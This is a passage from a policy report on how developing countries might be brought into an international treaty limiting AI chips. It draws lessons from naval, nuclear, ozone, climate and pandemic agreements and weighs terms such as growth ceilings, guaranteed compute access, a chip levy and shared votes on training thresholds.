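Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, thought this was a good bargain. The American economy was several times the size of Japan's, so without a treaty the gap between the fleets would probably have grown. Other officers thought 60% was humiliating and too little to win a war. They gained influence after 1930, when a second treaty extended the limits to cruisers and smaller ships. In 1934 Japan demanded the same limit for all the main navies, but the United States and Britain refused.

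Any party could end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, as early as the rules allowed, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Resentment of the ratio was only part of the reason Japan left the treaty. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and soon afterwards announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and a government with those ambitions might have rejected any limit. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance, and the treaty gave Japan no way to earn a larger share. Leaving also turned out badly for Japan, because once the limits were gone, the United States built far more ships than Japan could. An AI leader might similarly outbuild a latecomer that had rejected a freeze.

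Battleships took about three years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond. Finke reports that the quickest construction of a leading AI data centre took only around four months, and recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty. A state with a small chip quota could also rent computing time abroad, an option Japan did not have with American battleships.

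### A cut-off date for nuclear weapons

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, though China had tested its first bomb only in October 1964. Every other member must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections, however rich or powerful it becomes.

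Non-nuclear states received two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither article sets a funding amount, a warhead limit or a deadline.

Many developing countries did not support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, 95 states voted in favour, four voted against and 21 abstained. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, lists India, Brazil, Argentina and 13 African states among those that abstained. Every state that opposed the treaty or abstained has since joined, except India. Al Ramiah and colleagues count 191 states that have joined, more than for any other arms limitation agreement.

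Article IV probably explains only a small part of this success, since most members have never built a nuclear power station. Many had no realistic chance of getting a bomb and worried more that a neighbour might get one. The treaty's preamble, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, begins with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind. Joining also became the normal way to buy reactors and fuel, and members that break the rules risk losing that access.

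The disarmament promise has a mixed record. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, mainly because the United States and Russia made large cuts after the Cold War, but all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, frustrated non-nuclear states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons completely. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed.

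The NPT initially ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. This was the latecomers' best chance to press for better terms, but they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, mostly in return for further promises. They have not had a similar opportunity since, because the treaty no longer needs renewing.

### India's refusal and its exemption

India objected to the treaty's unequal terms and also had a security reason for staying out. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

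India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its rules eventually shut India out of most world trade in reactors and fuel. India tested again in 1998 and openly became a nuclear power.

In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export ban. India had promised to separate its civilian and military programmes, open the civilian facilities to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It gained much of the trade that Article IV of the NPT promises to members, but did not have to join the treaty or give up the bomb as non-nuclear members had.

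India's exemption may encourage other states to hold out, but India waited 34 years for it and had advantages that few others can match. It was a huge potential market, and the United States wanted a partner to balance China. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. The exemption was a political decision about one country, and India is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, largely because China objects.

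Nuclear exporters can also separate peaceful from military uses more easily than chip exporters can. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb needs about 90%, so a supplier can sell the fuel and withhold the means to enrich it further. The same AI chip can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous model. Border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, they cannot find AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology, and that governments do not yet agree on AI's risks as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

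Export controls on AI chips also came before any treaty, whereas the nuclear suppliers' group was formed after the NPT. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* dates the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime to the American controls of October 2022. The incumbents would therefore be offering to restore access that their own rules had restricted, which latecomers may not see as much of a concession.

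### Ten more years and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. It first targeted CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, but a phase-out could fail if China and India filled their new refrigerators with CFCs.

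Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* contains the terms for latecomers. A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals a head each year, when it joined or at any time before 1999. Americans were using more than a kilogram. A country that qualified had several advantages:

- **Time.** It could comply ten years later than rich countries, as long as the chemicals met its "basic domestic needs".
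- **Room to grow.** Its use could rise in the meantime, up to 0.3 kilograms a head.
- **A later baseline.** Its cuts started from its average use in 1995–1997, or from 0.3 kilograms a head if that was lower. Rich countries' baseline for the same chemicals was 1986.
- **Supply.** If it could not obtain enough of the chemicals before its own limits began, it could ask the other parties to act.

Under the later baseline, countries could have gained by using more chemicals during the measurement period, but the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms limited that gain.

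Article 5 also gave latecomers some protection if donors failed to pay. It said that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from rich ones. A country that could not meet its targets because this help was inadequate could notify the secretariat. The parties then had to consider the case at their next meeting, and could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

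These provisions date partly from 1990, when the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China and India had stayed out until then, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Besides the money, they had a trade reason to join, because the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

The fund has cost donors fairly little. Its budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, then between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period until 2023, according to the Multilateral Fund. It rose to $965 million for 2024–2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that $429 million of that $965 million came from earlier contributions and other sources, so adding up the budgets would count some money twice. By June 2026 the fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries over 35 years, according to the Multilateral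 Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. This is one and a half times the size of the AI fund Guterres has asked for.

Donors now give the fund less than experts estimate it needs. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The gap may be smaller than it looks if the $695 million leaves out money carried over from earlier years.

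Developing countries stopped using CFCs in 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

In Kigali in 2016, the parties extended the protocol to HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the earlier chemicals. This time they gave developing countries two timetables. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states got the slower one, partly because very hot countries depend heavily on air conditioning.

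| Permitted use, as a share of the baseline | Most developing countries | India, the Gulf states and others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2024–2028 | 2028–2031 |
| 90% | 2029–2034 | 2032–2036 |
| 80% | No such step | 2037–2041 |
| 70% | 2035–2039 | 2042–2046 |
| 50% | 2040–2044 | No such step |
| 20% | From 2045 | No such step |
| 15% | No such step | From 2047 |

For most developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC use in 2020–2022. The slower group, which includes India and the Gulf states, negotiated a baseline of 2024–2026, starting eight years after the agreement. Both groups may add 65% of their baseline for HCFCs, an older group of chemicals they are also giving up, because some of their equipment would switch to HFCs.

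According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and developing countries' HFC use began to fall in 2023, before most of them had to freeze it. The fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each.

Such small sums were enough because industry had substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, so the fund only had to pay for the conversion. A state that accepted a limit on AI chips would have no substitute and might lose the services that the extra chips would have provided, and compensating it for those would cost much more. The chemicals were also being phased out everywhere, so latecomers could expect to end up under nearly the same rule as the leaders, which they could not expect from a treaty that let incumbents keep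 their AI chips indefinitely.

### Targets for rich countries only

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further in treating rich and developing countries differently. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no binding targets, and some earned money by selling rich countries credits from projects that cut emissions. The buyers could count these credits towards their own targets.

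The protocol listed the countries that had targets, based on an earlier list from 1992, instead of setting an income or emissions threshold. South Korea had no target, although it had joined the OECD in 1996, and neither did Singapore, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. No date or level of emissions would automatically have given China or India a target.

Five months before the conference, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty limiting rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew in 2011.

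The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe and by emissions credits they bought. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40% between 1997 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the division between countries with targets and countries without them. Every party must submit a climate plan, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. The agreement keeps the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" but adds "in the light of different national circumstances". Rich countries must still provide finance.

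By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new climate plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the UN climate conference in Türkiye. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The draft also says that some projections before the agreement put warming above 4°C, and that around 2.6°C is now expected if countries carry out their current plans in full.

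Kyoto is often cited as evidence that exempting latecomers drives incumbents away, and the Senate's vote supports that. But the United States has since given notice of leaving the Paris Agreement twice, even though that agreement requires every party to submit a plan. Including latecomers was therefore not enough to keep the United States in. American governments may have cared at least as much about the cost of cutting emissions as about who else had to cut.

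An exemption for latecomers would at first do less harm in a chip treaty than it did in Kyoto. China and India were already large emitters in 1997, while the states with few AI chips hold a very small share of the world's compute. But even one exempt cluster could defeat the purpose of a chip treaty if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single large training run could be disastrous. One more exempt power station makes little difference, because emissions add up gradually. Letting each government choose its own limit, as Paris did, has a different problem, because a government would probably pick a chip limit higher than it expected to need.

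### Vaccines in return for pathogens

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the first vaccines. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reports that developing countries therefore worried about sharing dangerous pathogens and genetic data when they might be cut off from the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiations, partly to prevent such unequal access.

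Under Article 12 of the text published by the WHO, countries promise to quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential, and their genetic sequences, in exchange for access to medical products. Participating manufacturers sign binding contracts to give the WHO rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They must donate at least 10% of their production and sell the WHO the rest of the share at affordable prices. The WHO distributes the products by health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

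All parts of the system must start at the same time, so rich countries cannot get access to pathogens while putting off sharing vaccines. The rest of the agreement is much weaker. It provides for technology transfer only "as mutually agreed", and Third World Resurgence, a magazine that campaigns for developing countries, complains that the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments.

The governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, which they have not finished. They missed their first deadline of May 2026, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without the annex (WHO, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal. Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, saw considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds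 will follow from January to March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new deadline. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, which could take years, according to Greenup and Morich's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (2025).

The main dispute is about when the duty to provide benefits begins. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, says some rich countries want access to pathogens that might cause smaller emergencies without promising vaccines for those emergencies. Many countries, particularly rich ones, also want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. A delegate from a developing country said their side could not accept a duty to share pathogens while rich countries refused to share benefits at an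 early stage.

African countries call access and benefits "two inseparable pillars", according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. They have proposed that pathogens and data stay under the control of countries or regions. Before using the pathogens or data, a manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said nobody wanted their response to the next pandemic to "depend on charity".

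Their bargaining power has limits. Pakistan acknowledged the argument that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences anyway, but replied that this is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share more readily "when they can see what comes back". The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, also took no part in the final negotiations after it began leaving the WHO in 2025.

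Latecomers have less to trade in negotiations over AI than in those over vaccines. A dangerous virus can appear in any country, so vaccine makers may need help from the poorest ones, but Google needs nothing comparable from most G77 members to train a model. Some members do have minerals, cheap power or land for data centres. A treaty would also need their consent to inspections, though incumbents could try to control chips through export restrictions instead. AI chips also last for years, whereas vaccines are used up, so a fixed share of chip production would gradually give latecomers a large stock. Such a share would therefore be more valuable to them than a share of vaccines, and harder for incumbents to accept.

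### What kept states in, and what drove them away

Money helped most when latecomers' duties depended on it. The Multilateral Fund has paid out fairly modest sums, but Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a country explain a missed target by pointing to missing help. The NPT has no equivalent, so a state that finds the disarmament talks inadequate must still forgo nuclear weapons. Tying duties to aid also gives governments an excuse for breaking the rules, which would be more dangerous with AI than with ozone-depleting chemicals.

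The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay. The fixed period told latecomers how long they had and assured incumbents that the exemption would end. The US Senate approved the protocol, with the delay already in it, by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. Nine years later it voted unanimously against a climate treaty that would set no specific commitments for developing countries. The 1988 vote shows that senators were willing to accept easier terms for poor countries. It does not prove that a deadline would have won Senate support for the Kyoto Protocol, because cutting emissions would have cost American industry far more than replacing CFCs.

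A threshold lets a state's rank change with its situation, whereas the NPT's cut-off date fixes rank by what states had done by 1967. The Montreal Protocol made only limited use of this idea. Its test of 0.3 kilograms per person stopped mattering after 1999, and China still counts as a developing country under the protocol although it is the world's largest producer of HFCs. A threshold needs regular review if incumbents are to believe that successful latecomers will eventually take on full duties.

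The states that rejected a lower rank were ambitious and expected to rise. Japan was already a great power in 1934, and India had the scientists to build a bomb. Most weaker states accepted the NPT, though its terms were just as unequal for them, because they had little prospect of using the rights they gave up. The latecomers that could do most to undermine a treaty are therefore the most likely to reject unequal terms.

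An expiry date can give latecomers another chance to bargain, as the NPT's first 25-year term did, but it also lets a dissatisfied state leave, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty at its first opportunity. Finke compared eight earlier agreements and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He proposes that an AI limit last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax it. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Latecomers could then renegotiate their share regularly, though incumbents could also leave each time the limit came up for renewal.

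## Which terms might these states require before accepting a limit?

No government appears to have published the terms on which it would accept a limit on AI chips. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping comes closest, but it was about the pace of AI development. The leading powers have made no offer either. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow frontier development and said America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. That same weekend, President Xi offered developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

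Any list of terms must therefore be inferred from what these states have asked for, what they are building and what latecomers won in earlier treaties. Seven terms seem likely to matter, though no government has asked for all of them and some would oppose a few.

### Trading benefits for restraint

Several of the terms are forms of benefit sharing, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, has studied. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that leading states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. They suggest making these benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. Without such an offer, a country with a small AI industry may stay out for fear that the rules will hold the industry back.

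The effect of sharing depends on what the leaders share. A state that expects a share of the profits loses less by dropping out of the race, so it may give up risky projects of its own. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology may draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, because the technology brings it closer to the leader and raises its chance of winning. The leaders will probably share money and supervised computing time more readily than chips or know-how.

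One objection is that benefit sharing may be redundant, because markets already spread AI quickly. Most of the world can use the leading chatbots, and prices have been falling, although in early 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription still cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The objection is fairly strong for everyday uses of AI today, but it would be much weaker under a chip limit, which would restrict those markets.

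Latecomers have more reason to worry about coercion. A government that plans its hospitals around promised access is worse off if the supplier withdraws that access than if it had never been promised. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also point out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits from AI.

### Room to grow up to a ceiling

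In July 2025 the BRICS leaders declared that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, according to a report by D'Auria for the group's Brazilian presidency. This claim has the backing of BRICS members as different as India, the United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia. A right to develop AI is a larger demand than a right to use it, because rented chips and foreign models may be enough for use.

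A treaty could meet the demand by letting any state below a fixed ceiling add chips without asking permission, whatever its baseline. Negotiators would have to agree on the ceiling, and they could start from the withdrawn American framework for chip exports. Its allocation of about 50,000 chips per country could double if a government reached an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An approved company based in a middle-tier country could buy far more, up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

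The framework's limits were meant to keep middle-tier countries behind the leaders. Latecomers could ask instead for a ceiling based on the number of chips a dangerous training run needs. They would also want a veto on lowering that ceiling, because incumbents will sooner or later ask to lower it as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to AI chips could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that a more crowded market might push developers to cut back on safety testing. But a limit could leave a state room to buy chips while restricting what it trains on them. Inspectors could monitor large sites, and data centres already collect much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as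 power use and network traffic. That result comes from settings where operators cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Such monitoring would therefore work better for an ordinary commercial data centre than for a state that intended to cheat.

A latecomer could also lend its unused allowance to an incumbent by hosting the incumbent's chips or renting computing time to its companies. The United States is already trying to stop China from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As part of that effort, in November 2026 it began requiring export licences for advanced chips bought by companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers at higher risk of passing them to China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

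A treaty could discourage lending by counting a chip against both the host's ceiling and the user's. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, the chip would count against both countries' ceilings, so China would gain nothing by moving its work abroad. Data centres would have to identify their customers, and a determined customer could still split its work among several providers.

### Scheduled cuts by incumbents

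No developing country appears to have asked the leading countries to give up chips. The main reason to expect such a demand is the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejected and which set no deadline for disarmament. A chip treaty could instead set percentages and dates for the leading countries' cuts, and loosen the limits on latecomers if the leading countries missed those targets.

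The treaty could limit replacements instead of making incumbents scrap working chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Suppose an incumbent has 10 million chips, evenly spread in age, that each last five years. It must buy 2 million a year to keep its stockpile the same size. If the treaty let it buy only 1.6 million a year, the stockpile would shrink to 8 million in five years. The treaty would have to set the limit in computing power rather than number of chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that good tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on total data-centre compute.

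Getting incumbents to agree would be hard, and Trump's answer in September was discouraging. Aarne and Petrie offer a reason they might agree. In their simple model, two blocs choose between racing and keeping an agreement. Suppose each bloc values winning about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. Then a 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. The inputs are guesses. Because the model is about stopping a race, it supports a freeze better than cuts, which would leave incumbents with less than they have now.

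If incumbents refused to make cuts, they might offer what Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*. The leader would keep advancing but promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. A broader version would also rule out powerful new non-nuclear weapons that threaten others. India, which has nuclear weapons, might see some value in the narrow version, but a non-nuclear state outside any alliance would get very little from it. Checking the promise could eventually require monitoring the leader's entire research system. Lagging states have more bargaining power now than they will once they are far behind, so Aarne and Petrie expect that these states may hold out for limits that preserve the balance of power.

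### Access that no single state can cut off

The G77 has asked for "non-discriminatory" access, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed why a promise from one supplier may not be enough. The November export rule is another reason to doubt such a promise. All five countries it names belong to the G77, and Singapore's companies are on the list even though Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. According to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026), the rule also gives the US Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

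A treaty could give each eligible state a fixed number of GPU-hours a year on machines in at least three countries, some of them rivals. Each host country would keep copies of the state's models and data if the state's laws allowed it. If one host withdrew, the others would have to provide the hours it had supplied.

States and incumbents would negotiate the number of GPU-hours. Giving 100 states ten million GPU-hours a year each would take a billion hours, or about 114,000 GPUs running constantly. If these were H100s, they would be about 0.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At $2.50 an hour, the time would cost $2.5 billion a year. Each state would get four times what Shikoh Gitau estimated all of Africa needed in early 2026. Incumbents could afford this, and it would hardly slow them down.

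Researchers have proposed looser versions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty would let members use the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial applications. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. Neither arrangement would by itself stop the state hosting the machines from switching them off.

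Chips themselves might one day provide a stronger guarantee. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing, checks what the chip is doing and can refuse to let it run. It could require an *operating licence*, a digitally signed permission for that particular chip. The effect would depend on whose signature the chip needed:

- **A licence from any one of several states.** If the United States refused to sign for a data centre in Nairobi, a European or Chinese signature would keep it running. The licensing states could switch it off only if they all agreed.
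- **A licence from every bloc.** Any bloc could then disable much of the others' compute, which would give each a *mutual veto*. Aarne and Petrie do not expect blocs to use it regularly. Its purpose is to give lagging states leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

A latecomer would prefer the one-signature rule for its own chips and the veto for the incumbents' chips, but incumbents would be unlikely to accept both. A veto held by blocs might also do little for a small state, which would have to persuade its bloc to use it. The one-signature rule is more useful to a country that mainly fears being cut off, but it creates a security risk because one friendly licensor could keep a dangerous project running.

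Similar hardware could help enforce the sharing of models. In principle, chips could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with specified states, but this is hard to do without a trusted go-between. Aarne and Petrie think the treaty would more likely require sharing, perhaps at a market price, while the hardware protected the shared copy. The recipient could run the model in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer could not take the model back. This would address President Macron's complaint about foreign companies' off switches much better than an ordinary cloud account does.

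Latecomers would still have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in the security processor. To address this, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. Countries in neither bloc could trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. This might double the cost of the security features, for example from 5% to 10%.

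These hardware mechanisms are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. If work started in 2027, they would be in widespread use between 2032 and 2035. Until then, a guarantee would have to depend on contracts and on machines in several countries.

### A fund with compulsory payments

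The G77 has asked for "predictable" finance, but governments have not yet set up even the voluntary UN fund. With *assessed contributions*, a formula in the treaty would fix what each member owes. One simple formula would be a levy on chips. A levy of $50 a year on each H100-equivalent would raise about $1 billion a year from the world's stock at the end of 2025, so three years of the levy would raise the full $3 billion that Guterres wants. About $250 million of the yearly total would come from Google's chips. The annual levy is about 0.14% of what xAI paid per chip for Colossus, so it would barely affect anyone's decision to buy. Latecomers would pay more as their own stockpiles grew.

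Dennis and colleagues review other ways to raise money. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Both would give poor countries a stake in the industry's success, but a windfall promise pays nothing until profits pass the threshold, and companies may regret making it. OpenAI, for example, initially capped its investors' returns but by early 2025 was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

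Governments can also fail to pay into a compulsory fund. They are often late with their assessed UN dues, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's non-binding foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A chip treaty could enforce payment better, because it would need a register of chips anyway. The registrar could refuse to register a chip or renew its registration until the owner had paid. This would work only if the United States and China both let the registrar refuse their own companies.

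Latecomers might also insist that their duties lapse if the fund runs short, as the Montreal Protocol partly allowed. The treaty could suspend only reporting duties, or raise the poorer states' chip ceiling, and keep the training limits in force so that a shortfall wouldn't excuse a dangerous training run.

Money is more flexible than chips or computing time because governments can spend it on what they lack most, such as reliable electricity or trained staff.

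### Technology transfer

The Group of 77 and China wants technology transferred on preferential terms, which could include anything from a course in running data centres to a complete chip factory. A treaty would therefore need to list the technologies it covered. Negotiators would then have to settle prices, royalties and the number of people to train.

Chip factories would be the hardest concession for these states to win. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. A state could join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave.

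That is a sensible precaution, but it would keep latecomers dependent on foreign chips for as long as the treaty lasted. Treaty members might instead sell them equipment that makes only approved designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the factory machines that produce their security processors, so that an international representative would have to authorise any switch to another design. But a state leaving the treaty might break the lock, and nobody has shown that the idea works for a whole factory.

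Most countries could not build an advanced chip industry even with permission. Dennis and colleagues think that packaging and assembling chips, or building and running data centres, would be more realistic for them. Investment works best where a country already has related industries. A list that started with these activities would offer something to India or Malaysia without sharing the most sensitive machines.

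Contract terms also matter. Many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. The right to modify transferred technology would therefore be worth asking for. Training programmes have a different problem, because graduates can leave. In 2022, reportedly only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Without local laboratories and jobs, training may mostly benefit employers abroad.

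### A vote on thresholds and inspections

A treaty's most important number may be the amount of computing at which its training rules begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the lowest threshold in under a day and the highest in about 20 years. The lowest would affect university laboratories almost everywhere, while the highest would affect only large developers.

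The threshold would also have to change as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal in which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Other researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could change the training thresholds and the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. A state that joined late and had no seat on the council might suddenly find that a lawful project had become illegal.

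Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause training if it judged the risks unacceptable. Few developing countries have such an institute, so they would have little part in these decisions unless the treaty reserved places for them. The Group of 77 and China has asked for a larger role in setting standards, but it has not asked for a role in a body that could pause training.

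These states would have real influence if a new threshold needed both a majority of the incumbents and a majority of the latecomers. Each group would also supply a fixed share of the inspectors. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly has seven seats each for developed and developing countries. Negotiators would need to settle the size of the majorities and the number of inspectors from each group.

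The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could make a chip accept new rules only if the required share of members had approved them with digital signatures. The chip might also contain a few permissions that no later vote could remove, such as the right to keep running models that members had already approved as safe. A country whose clinics relied on one of those models might value that permission more than a seat on a committee.

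Voting could be too slow in an emergency, and more than 100 governments might block a necessary change. The treaty could let the technical body make a change at once, which would expire after 30 days unless both groups confirmed it. But if the danger were real and one group refused, the protection would expire too. Restrictions on the largest sites could therefore stay in force by default, while those on small clusters would need confirmation.

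Inspections would be intrusive even if these states had a vote. BRICS leaders want AI governance to operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty, while MIRI wants inspections within 24 hours when there are credible concerns. India might accept such visits more readily if Indian inspectors had the same rights in the United States and China.

### An exemption for small holdings, with verification paid for

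These states might require help with monitoring, since the Group of 77 and China have complained about standards that many countries cannot implement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that small states may hesitate to join its proposed agreement, because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. It proposes that richer members share the costs and provide technical help. Large founding members would do much of the early monitoring, when it costs the most.

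A state with few chips could ask to be exempt from routine inspections. If it had no large cluster and its chip total stayed below an agreed number, it would submit only a short yearly declaration. The treaty's budget would pay for any verification it did need.

The critical figure is the size of the largest cluster exempt from supervision. MIRI's draft sets it at 16 H100s, while the withdrawn American framework let each buyer import about 1,700 a year outside the national allocation. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 1,700 H100s could reach the draft's banned level of training in about a week, and 100 could reach it in four months. A treaty with such a strict training limit can therefore exempt only very small clusters, and a university that wants 1,700 unsupervised chips needs a treaty with a much higher limit.

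Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the exemption at the amount of compute that criminals could assemble anyway, for example from consumer graphics cards. A chip would run any program if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with slow outside connections. This would reduce security only slightly, since nobody can fully control computing on that scale.

Small exemptions could still add up. If 100 states each had 1,000 exempt chips, the total would be 100,000, and a developer might try to spread one training run across many of them. Slow connections between sites would make this harder, though methods for distributed training are improving. A government could also claim that some chips were stolen and secretly move them to a hidden site. Treaty members could disable the missing chips if they needed operating licences to run, but current chips do not have this feature. An exemption would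 therefore have to depend on sales records and spot checks for the next several years, which is one reason to keep it small.

### How four kinds of state might rank the terms

The table ranks the terms from 1 (most important) to 7. None of these states has published such a ranking, so this one is a judgement based on their plans and statements.

| Term | India | Least developed African state | Gulf buyer | South Korea |
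|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room to grow | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
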